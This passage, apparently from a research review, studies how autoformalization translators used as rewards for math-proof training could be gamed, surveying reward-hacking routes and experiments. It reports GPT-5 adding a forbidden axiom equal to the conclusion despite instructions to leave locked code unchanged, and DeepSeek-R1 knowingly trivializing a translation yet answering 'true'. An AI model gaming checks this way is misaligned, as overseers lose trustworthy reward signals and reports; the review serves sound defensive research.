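Here C is a supposed bound, and the library fact exists_nat_gt gives a natural number above it, which is a contradiction. The policy earns full reward for the step if the translator writes the termwise statement and nothing if it writes the uniform one. A consistency check could approve either translation, because the English supports both readings.

Step-level checking has a further weakness. The translator may use the termwise reading when the sentence is a claim to prove, and the uniform reading when the same sentence is the premise of the next step. A sequence of non-negative terms with a uniform bound has a convergent subsequence, so both steps pass and the false conclusion is accepted. In whole-proof checking, Lean compares what the first step proved with what the next one needs, and rejects the mismatch. However, an ambiguity in the theorem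 itself, or in a definition, can still go undetected. With answer-only checking, this exploit is almost impossible when the answer is a number, but there is some risk when it is a formula or a description.

Translators also misplace quantifiers even when the English is clear. *FormalMATH* (2025) gives an example in the claim that a prime p can be written as x² + 3y² exactly when p is 3 or leaves remainder 1 on division by 3. "There exist x and y" should cover only the equation, but the translation made it cover the whole "exactly when". The prime 5 can't be written in that form and fails the condition, so choosing x = y = 0 makes both sides false and the formal claim holds. The same choice works for every prime that fails the condition, which makes half of the theorem trivial.

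Such errors compile easily enough that *FormalRx* (2026) has a model produce them on purpose. Its instructions distinguish changes that strengthen a statement, such as replacing "there exists" with "for all", from changes that weaken it. A strengthened statement is harder to prove, so only the weakening changes make the reward easier to earn.

The policy could find this route through variation in word order, since mathematical English often puts a quantifier at the end of the sentence. *Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, 2026) describes a system that converts formal statements into English by fixed rules, and one output is "ab + bc is even for all integers b". This is harmless with a single quantifier, but in "aₙ is at most some constant C for all n", the reader has to guess which quantifier comes first. If the translator gives one word order the provable reading more often, training will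 make that order more common, even if the policy has no concept of quantifiers.

### Dropped and added conditions

> Twelve candies are shared among some children, and each child gets 4. How many children are there? Answer: 6.

The right answer is 3. In a version of this problem in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, the translator kept only the requirement that the answer divide 12. With 6 as the answer, that amounts to

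```lean
theorem kids : 6 ∣ 12 := by norm_num
```

where the vertical bar means "divides". Every divisor of 12 is now provable, including 3 and 6, while 5 still fails. A faithful version keeps the share of 4, and Lean rejects it if 6 replaces 3:

```lean
theorem kids_faithful (k : ℕ) (h : k * 4 = 12) : k = 3 := by omega
```

Whether losing a condition helps the policy depends on whether the condition was a hypothesis or a requirement on the answer. In the faithful version, "each child gets 4" is a hypothesis, which Lean may use. Without it, Lean would have to prove that every natural number equals 3. In the flawed version, the missing condition was a requirement on the answer, so losing it left less to prove. The same paper has a second such case, a problem that asks for the quotient when x⁶ − 3 is divided by x + 1. The translation did not require the remainder to be a constant, so any quotient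 works with a suitable remainder, and Lean accepted both 1 and 2.

A translator has more chances to drop a condition when the text is long. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to translate a logic textbook into Lean. One inference rule for "for all" had a side condition at the very end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Lean accepted the resulting rule, although it permits unsound inferences. The researchers traced the mistake because a later theorem about the rules could not be proved. A reward loop that only used such a rule to derive results would not expose the mistake this way, because an over-permissive rule makes proofs easier.

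The translator's own repairs can also lead to undeserved proofs. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) note in *SAGE* that a translator that gets feedback only from the compiler often makes its code compile by dropping or trivializing hypotheses. Guo and colleagues saw a related effect when students forgot a transpose and so multiplied matrices of incompatible sizes. The statement could not compile as written, and the translator corrected it despite instructions to keep the student's meaning even when it was wrong. A translator is thus more likely to silently correct a mistake that causes a type error than one that still compiles.

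A translator can also add too much. Consider this text:

> For a natural number n, let p be the prime n² + n + 41. Since p is prime, n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n.

This is false at n = 40, where the value is 1681 = 41². The word "let" makes the assumption look like a definition, and a translator that turns it into hypotheses gets

```lean
theorem always_prime (n p : ℕ) (hp : Nat.Prime p)
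    (h : p = n^2 + n + 41) : Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := by
  rw [← h]; exact hp
```

Lean accepts this because the hypotheses hp and h together state the goal. LeanSide once passed a wrong student step for a similar reason. It classified the step as a repetition of a known fact, and it does not verify such steps.

If the added hypotheses contradict each other, Lean accepts any conclusion. One problem in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* states that y varies inversely with √x and that y = 15 when x = 24, and asks for x when y = 3. The answer is 600. The translation assumed both y = 15 and y = 3 for the same y, so Lean accepted the wrong answers 576 and 1200.

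A wrong type can have the same effect. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) changed a 45 to 51 in a correct reasoning step that involved 3ˣ = 5. The translator declared x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim followed from an impossible premise. For the original step, the translator had correctly declared x a real number. This is one example, but a translator that makes mistakes mainly when the text is wrong is the worst kind for a reward. The researchers think silent correction is a likely side effect of training translators to produce correct Lean proofs.

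People make these errors too. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found competition problems whose formal versions omitted part of the problem, added helpful assumptions or used the wrong type. They compare giving no credit with giving full credit for proofs of excessively simplified versions. A reward loop without a reliable consistency check gives full credit.

With answer-only checking, the policy controls only the value it submits. If the hypotheses are contradictory, every answer can pass, so none has an advantage. A loose statement is worse because it favours some wrong values. If it only requires the answer to divide some number, 1 always passes, so a policy might drift towards answers like 1 on problems it can't solve. Step-level checking is more exposed because earlier lines become hypotheses of later steps, so a phrase like "let p be the prime" can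 easily add an unproved assumption. In a whole proof, the same phrase should become an intermediate claim, and Lean will reject it without a proof unless the translator moves it into the theorem's hypotheses. The policy could find these weaknesses by chance as it varies how it introduces objects ("let", "take", "recall that") and where it puts its conditions.

### Translator-pleasing style

The last route is conjecture. Return to the problem of the smallest value of x² − 6x + 11 over the integers, which is 2, and suppose the policy answers 11 with this text:

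> Let x : ℕ. Then x^2 - 6*x + 11 ≥ 11, by Nat.le_add_left.

The text is half Lean already. It declares a type, writes the formula in code and names a library lemma. A translator could simply copy it:

```lean
theorem least (x : ℕ) : 11 ≤ x^2 - 6*x + 11 :=
  Nat.le_add_left 11 (x^2 - 6*x)
```

Lean accepts this because of the natural-number subtraction described earlier. In ordinary mathematics, the text is false at x = 3. Milder versions would be wording close to the translator's training data, a hint such as "this follows by nlinarith", or phrasing so similar to a famous theorem that the translator writes that theorem instead.

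No published study appears to show a policy learning to write for a particular translator. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* found that paraphrasing a correct proof changes how often translators succeed, so a policy could learn to favor wordings that succeed more often. But the paraphrases were not designed to mislead, and the paper leaves testing edits chosen to defeat a given translator for future work.

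Much of this style could be harmless or even useful. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) describes a system that rewrites proofs into "Lean-friendly" prose before translation. It replaces words such as "similarly" and "obviously" with explicit steps, and spells out the conditions of an induction or a proof by contradiction. A policy that learned to write this way would lose less reward on correct proofs, and people would probably find its proofs easier to check.

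In the notation of the previous section, a style is harmless if it raises d(y), the chance of a deserved acceptance, and harmful if it raises u(y), the chance of an undeserved one. One could tell them apart by rewriting known wrong proofs in the learned style and seeing whether Lean accepts more of them. For some number theory problems whose variables have a limited range, the retry prompt in the *Chain of States* system also makes the text irrelevant by advising the translator to ignore the written proof and check every case.

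The more text the translator sees, the more chances a policy has to use this route, although even the answer "11, for x : ℕ" could carry a type into the translation. A policy could discover this route without intent, as it could the others, but perhaps more slowly. This is because policies use the word "clearly" all the time, while they rarely cite a Lean lemma in the middle of an English proof unless they have also trained on Lean.

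### Which checks leave which routes open

| Route | Answer-only | Step-level | Whole-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague prose | Open if the answer can restate the question | Open: the prover proves what the step only asserts | Open: the translator or prover fills the gaps |
| Ambiguous prose | Nearly closed for numbers | Open: the reading can also shift between steps | Open in the theorem and definitions; Lean catches shifts between steps |
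| Dropped or added conditions | Open through the problem's translation; the policy picks only the value | Open: earlier lines become hypotheses | Open where the translator writes the theorem or definitions |
| Translator-pleasing style (conjecture) | Nearly closed | Open | Open, with the most room |

The whole-proof column assumes that the translator writes the theorem's Lean statement as well as the proof. If someone has already checked the statement and the translator can't alter it, Lean's acceptance establishes the right theorem, so no ambiguity, lost condition or added hypothesis in the policy's text can get a false theorem accepted. Those faults can still hide mistakes in the argument, and the vague proof of a true theorem still passes.

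## Tests of translators and models without training

The routes in the previous section are mostly invented examples, so they don't show how real translators behave. Several groups have tested this without training anything. Some reworded correct mathematics and checked whether the Lean code changed. Others gave translators text with mistakes in it and checked whether the mistakes carried over into the Lean code. One group had language models write both the translation and the proof, and looked for signs that the models distorted the translation to get a proof accepted.

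### Rewording correct mathematics

Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks. The models translated the competition problems of miniF2F into Isabelle, another proof assistant, and the undergraduate problems of ProofNet into Lean. Each model also wrote new English versions of the problems from the formal statements, and both models then translated both sets. On ProofNet, 37.5% of Claude's first attempts compiled from the original wording, 45.3% from GPT-4o-mini's wording, and 47.2% from Claude's own. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 9.7% on the original wording to about 7% on either new one.

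It is hard to conclude much from these numbers, because the study measured whether code compiled and how many words it shared with a reference answer, and neither establishes that a translation is faithful. The new English also came from formal code, which may have made it easier to translate back. The most relevant detail for a reward is that the Lean prompt told the translator to "make reasonable assumptions" if the text was underspecified. That is sensible when someone wants usable Lean, but in a reward loop it tells the translator to fill the gaps in vague text that should earn nothing.

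Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, controlled the wording more tightly by writing 60 fixed rules, each of which changes one feature of the English (for example "if … then" to "whenever") and leaves every formula alone. They applied the rules to 185 ProofNet problems and 244 from miniF2F, and tested four OpenAI models (o1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4) and three open 7-billion-parameter translators. The OpenAI models gave identical output when the researchers repeated a request, so any difference in their output came from the wording. A program then tried to prove that the Lean translations of the original and reworded problems were equivalent.

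The two versions matched in only 19% to 56% of pairs, depending on the model and benchmark. Most mismatches arose because at least one version didn't compile. On ProofNet the usual fault was an invented library name, such as SimpleGroup where the library has IsSimpleGroup, and on miniF2F it was malformed code. When both versions compiled, they were nearly always equivalent. The match rates don't quite fit the compilation figures. The researchers count a pair as a mismatch if either version fails to compile, yet both versions compiled in only 7% to 21% of the OpenAI models' pairs, which should cap those models' match rates at 21%. The match rates were probably counted some other way and are best read as rough, but the finding about compilation doesn't depend on them.

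The third study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (June 2026), tested translation of whole proofs. Seven models received 244 problems from miniF2F and 500 from MATH-500. Each problem came in its original wording, in two free rewordings and in two numbered, step-by-step versions. An output counted as fully correct if Lean accepted it and a language-model judge found that both the formal statement and the formal proof matched the English. On miniF2F, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's share of fully correct outputs rose from 1.2% on the original wording to 12.7% on one of the free rewordings, although the mathematics was the same. The share for ProofBridge, a model trained specifically to translate proofs, fell from 21.3% to 17.6%.

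The first of these changes is much more convincing than the second. It amounts to about 3 problems against 31. Lean accepted 5.7% of DeepSeek's outputs on the original wording and 28.7% on the new one, while the share of formal proofs that the judge matched to the English stayed at 40.2%. The share of formal statements that matched rose only from 57.4% to 64.3%. So the rewording mainly helped the model write valid code, which agrees with what Feng and colleagues found for statements. The gain didn't carry over to MATH-500, where the same model did worse on all four rewordings than on the original.

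ProofBridge fell from about 52 problems to 43, and much of that drop may be chance. To check, the researchers drew eight outputs per text. Two outputs disagreed on whether they were fully correct 18.4% of the time when they came from the same text and 20.1% of the time when they came from different wordings. For this model, the effect of wording is small compared with the randomness of sampling.

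All three studies used correct mathematics, so the differences they found are in how often correct text is rejected. A policy could earn more reward by adopting wording that compiles, which is probably harmless, but the studies don't measure whether that wording also makes wrong text more likely to be accepted.

### Whether a wrong number survives translation

The June 2026 study comes closer to answering that question, because the researchers also planted errors. They changed one number or one symbol in a proof or a statement, and a judge recorded whether the Lean code contained the changed version or the original. In one MATH-500 solution, they changed "rewrite 4 as 2²" to "rewrite 4 as 5²", but ProofBridge's Lean code still rewrote 4 as 2².

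This was the usual outcome. The five general-purpose models and provers among the seven models tested kept an average of 6.3% of the altered numbers and symbols in proofs. ProofFlow, which translates a proof lemma by lemma, kept 26.1%, and ProofBridge kept 41.8%. These shares exclude the many outputs in which the judge could find neither the original nor the altered version, often because one automated tactic had proved the whole goal without writing the number down.

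Changes to the statement survived translation more often than changes to the proof. On miniF2F, ProofBridge kept 79% of the altered numbers in statements, against 39% in proofs. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the strongest of the seven overall, was the exception. It restored the original number in 77% of the altered statements on miniF2F and 86% on MATH-500, where the statement includes the answer to be proved. The researchers attributed this to the model recalling or re-deriving the original problem. Both benchmarks are widely used, so the model may do this less on problems it has never seen, though a model good enough to solve the problem could still work out the correct number.

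The paper also gives acceptance rates for the altered texts, and these are the nearest thing in this literature to a direct measurement of false acceptance in whole-proof checking. For miniF2F they are:

| Text given to the translator | Gemini-3.1-Pro: Lean accepts | Gemini-3.1-Pro: judge also approves | ProofBridge: Lean accepts | ProofBridge: judge also approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.3% | 17.2% | 37.3% | 21.3% |
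| One number changed in the proof | 48.5% | 17.0% | 36.1% | 12.9% |
| One number changed in the statement | 46.3% | 3.1% | 29.1% | 6.2% |

With Gemini as the translator, Lean's verdict alone doesn't separate the original texts from the altered ones. The judge catches most of the altered statements but has almost no effect on altered proofs, where the approved share drops from 17.2% to 17.0%. If every altered text counted as wrong, Youden's index J, the gap between the acceptance rates of correct and wrong text, would be about 0.14 for the altered statements and 0.002 for the altered proofs. At J = 0.002, a policy would learn almost nothing about getting its numbers right. ProofBridge reaches about 0.08 on proofs, which is still a weak signal.

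Some of the altered texts will still have been correct, so these figures understate J somewhat. The prompts also asked for Lean code that compiles, as is usual for these models, and did not ask the translator to preserve errors. The researchers think a prompt or a training objective that rewards preserving them might help. A random misprint in a sound proof is also a mild mistake, because the correct version is obvious from the context, whereas a policy's wrong proof of a hard theorem will often have no easy repair.

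### Students' mistakes and the compiler loop

LeanSide, the system that checks undergraduates' proofs, provides evidence from students' own mistakes rather than planted ones. Guo and colleagues ran it in a linear algebra course and analysed 23 sessions in which students wrote and revised proofs. Reviewers who knew the course compared every step with its Lean translation. They found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (18.8%), so an incorrect step was about eleven times as likely to be mistranslated.

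The loop that revises the Lean code until it compiles caused 12 of these cases by putting back the missing transposes described earlier and fixing similar slips. In most of the others, the translator turned vague or trivial steps into stronger claims than the student had made.

This asymmetry matters for a reward because a wrong step can earn something only if the translator misstates it. The error rate relevant to exploitation is therefore the one on wrong steps, which was close to one in five for LeanSide's translator. Someone who tested it only on correct text, as most benchmarks do, would measure an error rate of about 2% and might expect false acceptances to be about as rare. The average over all steps in the course was only 3.5%.

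That rate is also an average over the mistakes students made. If more of a policy's wrong steps involved mismatched dimensions or missing transposes, the translator would silently repair a larger share of its wrong steps without itself changing.

LeanSide's results are still much better than those of the June 2026 models, which restored most altered numbers. This may be partly because LeanSide writes each step as a separate formal statement before anything tries to prove it, which gives the translator less opportunity to replace the student's argument with its own. Guo and colleagues report that the system rarely passed an incorrect or incomplete whole proof. Even if the translator repairs one step, the proof's other steps still have to pass. The system was more often too strict, finding fault with 15 of the 56 fully correct proofs.

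The students were a further safeguard because the interface showed them the system's interpretation of their work in English. In 11 revisions, they found their own mistake by noticing that the system had corrected it. In three cases they missed an unfaithful translation, usually because the step had a green mark beside it and they went straight to the steps with errors. A reward loop has no student to read the translation back, so its consistency check has to catch unfaithful translations, and the policy's update receives only the green mark.

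### Compiling code that misstates the theorem

The share of compiling translations that are unfaithful depends heavily on the translator and on how it got the code to compile. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang and colleagues had several systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. A translation passed if it compiled and GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro each scored it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

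Their main system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could draft with a specialised translator, search Lean's library and read Lean's error messages. It produced compiling code for 198 statements, and the judges accepted 131 of those. Three reviewers read the other 67 without knowing the judges' verdicts and, by majority vote, found 54 unfaithful. So at least 27% of the code that compiled misstated the theorem. An expert also found 3 errors in a random sample of 70 accepted translations, which suggests the true figure is nearer 30%.

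The researchers switched the agent's tools on and off to see which of them produced the errors.

| System | Compiled, of 227 | Accepted by the judges | Rejections that further review confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no tools | 54 | 45 | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2, Lean's error messages only | 203 | 127 | not reviewed |
| GPT-5.2, all tools | 198 | 131 | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no tools | 214 | 189 | 1 of 25 |
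| Claude Opus 5.5, no tools | 218 | 189 | 3 of 29 |

(Human reviewers confirmed the errors of the agent with all tools, and language models those of the other systems. For the last two rows GPT-5.2 was the only judge.)

Lean's error messages nearly quadrupled the number of translations that compiled and almost tripled the number accepted, so anyone building a reward would want to use them. But they also raised the number of translations that compiled and were rejected from 9 to 76. The agent's run stops as soon as Lean reports success. Its prompt includes an instruction to check faithfulness first, but nothing enforces this. The same loop repaired the students' matrices, and here it distorted text that was already mostly correct. The judges accepted 83% of the translations from runs of one or two steps and 12% of those from runs of 19 steps or more, though part of this gap may arise because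 harder statements take more steps.

A policy couldn't exploit every unfaithful translation. One of the confirmed errors is in the translation of a true theorem, which says that a nonempty set of square matrices, closed under products and inverses, must contain the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity, which makes the translated theorem false. Cornish and colleagues call this kind of failure error induction, and in a reward loop a correct text loses its reward because of it. Other systems in the study made errors that a policy could exploit, including tautologies, statements that were simply "True", and hypotheses that nothing could satisfy. The paper doesn't divide its totals between the two kinds of error, so it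 is unclear how much of the agent's unfaithful code a policy could have exploited.

The last two rows of the table show how far translators have improved. In a single attempt with no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced more statements that compiled than the GPT-5.2 agent did, and nearly all of their rejections were due to the judge's mistakes or defective statements in the textbooks. As the judge, GPT-5.2 gave a 10 and a 2 to essentially identical translations by the two models. The review misses about one error in six, Claude Opus 5.5 took part in reviewing its own work, and nobody checked the accepted translations, so the real error rates are higher than the table suggests, though probably still low.

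These results do not show that strong translators are safe from exploitation, because nearly all of the statements were true. The June 2026 study found that Gemini-3.1-Pro, its most capable translator, was also among the least likely to carry a wrong number into Lean. A model that knows more mathematics makes fewer mistakes on correct text, but it is also better able to see how a wrong text should be corrected. The most obvious gap in this literature is a test of whether the newest models, when told to preserve errors, do so on a large set of wrong proofs.

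Better translators also make a consistency check less useful. Zhang and colleagues consider a judge that wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a translator's compiling output is wrong, 79% of the judge's rejections are real errors. If only 1% is wrong, the figure is 8%, and the check mostly takes reward away from correct text. In a reward loop, the translator can have the low error rate on the policy's correct answers and a much higher one on its wrong answers.

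### When one model writes the translation and the proof

The tests so far concern translators that gain nothing from their errors. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tests whether a model that has to produce a proof will translate unfaithfully to get one. It defines formalization gaming as unfaithfulness that lets Lean accept a proof that a faithful translation would not have allowed. The definition depends only on the outcome, not on the model's intentions, and is close to what u(y) measures.

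The study used 303 logic problems in ordinary English, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion, and the model must decide whether the premises make the conclusion true, false or uncertain. These problems leave a lot of room for gaming because there is no library of standard definitions, so the model has to invent the predicates and write every premise as an axiom. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 attempted every problem three times in each of four conditions, with up to three tries at getting the code to compile.

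In the baseline condition, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof in one pass and chose its own answer. In the directed condition, the prompt told it which answer to prove, once for "true" and once for "false", and allowed it to report failure. A faithful translation allows a proof of at most one of the two answers unless the premises contradict each other, so proving both is a warning sign that the translation is unfaithful. The nudged condition added a hint that a literal translation "may not be sufficient" and removed the worked example of a model reporting failure. In the two-stage condition, the model first wrote the axioms and theorem without a proof. A second call received this code and the original English, and had to add the proof without changing anything else.

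When the models did everything in one pass, they rarely cheated. Their code compiled in 87% to 99% of cases. When a model couldn't prove the answer the prompt demanded, it usually reported failure. It did so in 40% to 76% of the directed and nudged attempts. The table gives the number of FOLIO attempts that ended in a compiled proof of a wrong answer.

| Condition | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
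| Baseline | 21 of 609 (3.4%) | 20 of 609 (3.3%) |
| Directed | 40 of 1,218 (3.3%) | 38 of 1,218 (3.1%) |
| Nudged | 59 of 1,218 (4.8%) | 40 of 1,218 (3.3%) |
| Two-stage | 111 of 609 (18.2%) | 72 of 609 (11.8%) |

Demanding a particular answer didn't raise the rate, and the nudge raised it slightly for GPT-5 only. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 124 errors from the one-pass conditions and found that 95 rested on faithful translations. A faithful translation can still lead to an error because the benchmarks themselves have faults. One FOLIO problem, for example, has premises stating both that James works in the lab and that he doesn't, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Unfaithful translations were involved in 35% of the nudged errors and 16% of those in the other two conditions, but these percentages represent only 17 and 12 cases. Kim and colleagues report finding no evidence of systematic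 gaming in one-pass generation, and these results support that conclusion.

In the two-stage condition, wrong answers were several times as common, and most of them were proofs of a definite answer where the premises settled nothing. In 107 cases GPT-5 added an axiom during the proof stage, although it was instructed not to modify the axioms. The researchers set aside two cases from faulty problems and had the judge classify the other 105. In 59 of these, the new axiom was the conclusion to be proved. Another 17 added common knowledge that the premises left out, 13 were inventions, and 12 contradicted the existing axioms, which makes any statement provable. On 73 of the 88 problems where GPT-5 fabricated an axiom, it did so in some runs and not in others. The runs with fabrication had used more attempts, so the model seems to fabricate axioms after failing to find a proof without them.

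The second-stage prompt probably encouraged it. The prompt defines the task as supplying a valid proof, its only example is a success, and the model can't go back to repair a poor translation from the first stage. Kim and colleagues list this inability to go back as a limitation of their design, but reward loops share it, because a prover in such a loop also receives a fixed statement and is only asked to prove it.

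DeepSeek-R1 altered the locked code in only two cases. Its errors came earlier, in the translation of the premises, so comparing the two stages can't reveal them.

### Case 177

One FOLIO problem shows both behaviours. A premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and another places the last summer Olympic games in Tokyo. The conclusion is that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. Any reader would accept this, and the benchmark's answer is "true". A strict translation, however, has one predicate for winning in a place and another for winning at an event. In simplified form, and leaving out the declarations of the names, it is

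```lean
axiom P2 : HeldIn LastOlympics Tokyo
axiom P3 : WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo
theorem goal : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics := sorry
```

Nothing here connects places with events, so no proof exists. The missing piece is a general rule that whoever wins the most medals in the place where an event is held wins the most at the event:

```lean
axiom bridge : ∀ c e p, HeldIn e p →
    WonMostMedalsInLocation c p → WonMostMedalsInEvent c e
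theorem goal : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics :=
  bridge US LastOlympics Tokyo P2 P3
```

GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, found that it couldn't derive the conclusion, and in the second stage added the conclusion itself:

```lean
axiom extra : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics
theorem goal : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics := extra
```

Lean accepted this, but GPT-5 then reported "uncertain", in effect disowning its own proof. DeepSeek-R1 removed the difficulty in the first stage, by translating the premise about Tokyo as a premise about the Olympics:

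```lean
axiom usMedals : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
theorem goal : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic := usMedals
```

The premise and the goal are now the same formula. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its visible reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but used it anyway and reported "true". The judge did not flag the translation.

A program can compare the axioms before and after the proof stage and reject GPT-5's proof automatically, much as the comparator tool checks a proof against a reference file. Such a comparison can't catch the fault in DeepSeek-R1's version, because the fault is already in the reference. An answer key would mark DeepSeek-R1 right and GPT-5 wrong, although only GPT-5 admitted it had no proof. Using either check as the reward would favour the behaviour that is harder to detect.

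In another case, the English mentions "a design by Max", and DeepSeek-R1 translated "by" with a predicate meaning that Max adores the design. Its reasoning mentioned the substitution and concluded that the answer was uncertain, but the model answered "true" when the correct answer was "false". The judge missed this as well. When the researchers checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they found six subtle errors it had missed. The count of unfaithful translations in the one-pass conditions is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how many of DeepSeek-R1's two-stage proofs resemble Case 177.

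The same experiment produced a natural example of the ambiguous quantifiers discussed in the previous section. The translator rendered "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a claim about some person in one run and about every person in another, which changed whether the goal was provable. A pipeline that allows several translation attempts and accepts any success can therefore accept whichever reading is provable.

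### From a few hundred problems to a training run

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the model that writes the Lean is also trying to produce a proof. In the reward loop, the policy writes English and a separate model translates it, so the experiment is more informative about translators and provers under pressure to finish than about policies. It does suggest that models of this generation don't usually look for a loophole when they can admit failure. But both models are more than a year old, and neither was rewarded for a proof that passed or penalized for admitting failure. In a reward loop, admitting failure earns zero, and training makes it rarer.

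Small tests can also miss rare exploits. If a behaviour never appears in 303 independent attempts, the usual statistical rule puts its true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. That would be reassuring for a product that people use occasionally, but training samples far more answers. A modest hypothetical run of 1,000 updates, each with 64 problems and eight answers per problem, produces 512,000 answers. If a wording that fools the translator turns up once in 10,000 answers, a test on a few hundred problems would almost certainly miss it, while the training run would produce it about 50 times. When the other seven answers to the problem fail, GRPO gives the answer with that wording the largest advantage possible in a group of eight, and under the tilted-policy formula its odds grow exponentially with the gap in reward.

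The arithmetic shows only that training would have the chance to find a rare exploit, which could still fade, as some of Egashira and colleagues' planted triggers did. Predicting whether a policy would adopt the exploit requires the acceptance rates of wrong texts in many styles. The paraphrase studies varied the style but kept the mathematics correct. LeanSide and the planted errors supplied wrong mathematics, but nobody rewrote the same wrong text in several styles to see which version was accepted most often. A policy in training would in effect make that comparison on every problem it couldn't solve.

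## Training runs with a translator in the reward

No research paper appears to describe a training run that uses a translator to turn whole written proofs into Lean and rewards the policy according to whether Lean accepts them. Two published runs come close to testing how a policy responds to a translator. In JURY-RL, a fixed translator turns only the policy's answers into Lean, not the reasoning behind them. In PRoSFI, the policy writes the formal steps itself, so there is no separate translator to exploit.

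### How JURY-RL sets the reward

The policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and a program picks out the most common final answer. The translator, Goedel-Formalizer-V2, receives the question and that answer. A second model, QwQ, checks the translation, and a third, Goedel-Prover-V2, looks for a proof. Each has 32 billion parameters, and all three stay fixed during training. If Lean accepts a proof, every solution with that answer earns 1 and the others earn 0. Checking one answer per problem saves computing time, and Chen and colleagues found that checking the two or three most common answers gave the same final accuracy.

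If Lean accepts no proof, giving all eight solutions zero reward would teach the policy nothing, so Chen and colleagues use a substitute reward, ResZero. It slightly penalizes the most common answer and ranks the remaining solutions by how many of the others agree with them. Suppose four solutions answer A, three answer B and one answers C, and the prover can't prove A. With the paper's training settings, GRPO gives the A solutions an advantage of about −0.02, the B solutions +0.84 and the C solution −2.42. Training therefore reinforces B, which Lean has never checked. If A is wrong, B usually is too, because 78% to 85% of the groups with a wrong most common answer contained no correct answer. These false acceptances don't involve the translator.

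ResZero still beat a zero reward by 1.3 points on average across the three policy models, and it kept the policy producing a variety of answers.

### Accuracy against an answer key and a model judge

Chen and colleagues trained three models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with six passes over the data. For comparison, they also trained each model with rewards based on the true answers, and with rewards based on the verdicts of a 72-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the average score on five mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, GSM8K and AMC), calculated from the paper's result for each benchmark.

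| Policy | Before training | Answer key | Model judge | JURY-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.2% | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.6% | 32.0% | 31.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% | 48.4% | 43.8% | 46.9% |

JURY-RL beat the judge with all three policies and came close to the answer key. For the 7B model in mathematics, the paper's benchmark scores put JURY-RL 1.5 points behind the answer key, but a separate summary puts it 1.5 points ahead.

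Gaps of this size probably mean little, because runs like these can vary a great deal, as one of the paper's comparisons suggests. In plain majority voting, every solution with the most common answer earns 1. Another variant gives the same reward whether or not Lean accepts the answer, so by the paper's formula the two rewards are identical. Yet the 7B model scored 71.0% on MATH-500 after plain majority voting and 51.4% after the variant, and the variant scored zero on both AIME sets. Either the two programs differ in a way the paper doesn't mention, or two runs with the same reward can end very differently, in which case one stable run is limited evidence that the next would be stable.

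Chen and colleagues also optimized more heavily by training directly on the benchmark problems, without their answers, for 30 passes. Under majority voting, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC rose slightly and then fell below its starting point, which is over-optimization. Under JURY-RL, accuracy kept improving. A 14B model averaged 49.8% across the five benchmarks with JURY-RL and 46.2% with majority voting.

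### Whether false acceptances grew during training

On the training set, the Lean pipeline had 84.5% precision and 88.0% recall, while the judge had 75.9% precision and 96.1% recall. Assuming about half of the answers were correct, as at the start of a run with the 7B model, the Lean pipeline accepted about 17% of the wrong answers and the judge about 32%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the missing precision mainly to translation and consistency checking, and their tests of the components support this. About 12% of the translations that the consistency checker approved were unfaithful on MATH-500, and 18% to 20% were on two outside benchmarks. Increasing the prover's attempts from one to sixteen raised recall from about 30% to nearly 90%, but it left precision about the same and barely changed the policy's final accuracy. This agrees with the theoretical prediction that false rejections mostly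 slow learning.

The researchers also tracked precision during training and describe it as staying around 85%, but they don't give figures for each checkpoint. Two other measurements from the run with the 7B model allow a rough check. The last two rows of this table are calculated assuming that precision was 84.5% throughout.

| | Start | Update 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer is correct | 50.9% | 67.9% |
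| Lean verifies the most common answer | 53.0% | 70.7% |
| Verified but wrong | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Share of wrong answers that Lean verifies | 17% | 34% |

The verified share grew by 17.7 points and the correct share by 17.0. The verified share would have grown much more than the correct share if the policy had found many wrong answers that the pipeline accepts, so runaway exploitation through the final answer is unlikely in this run.

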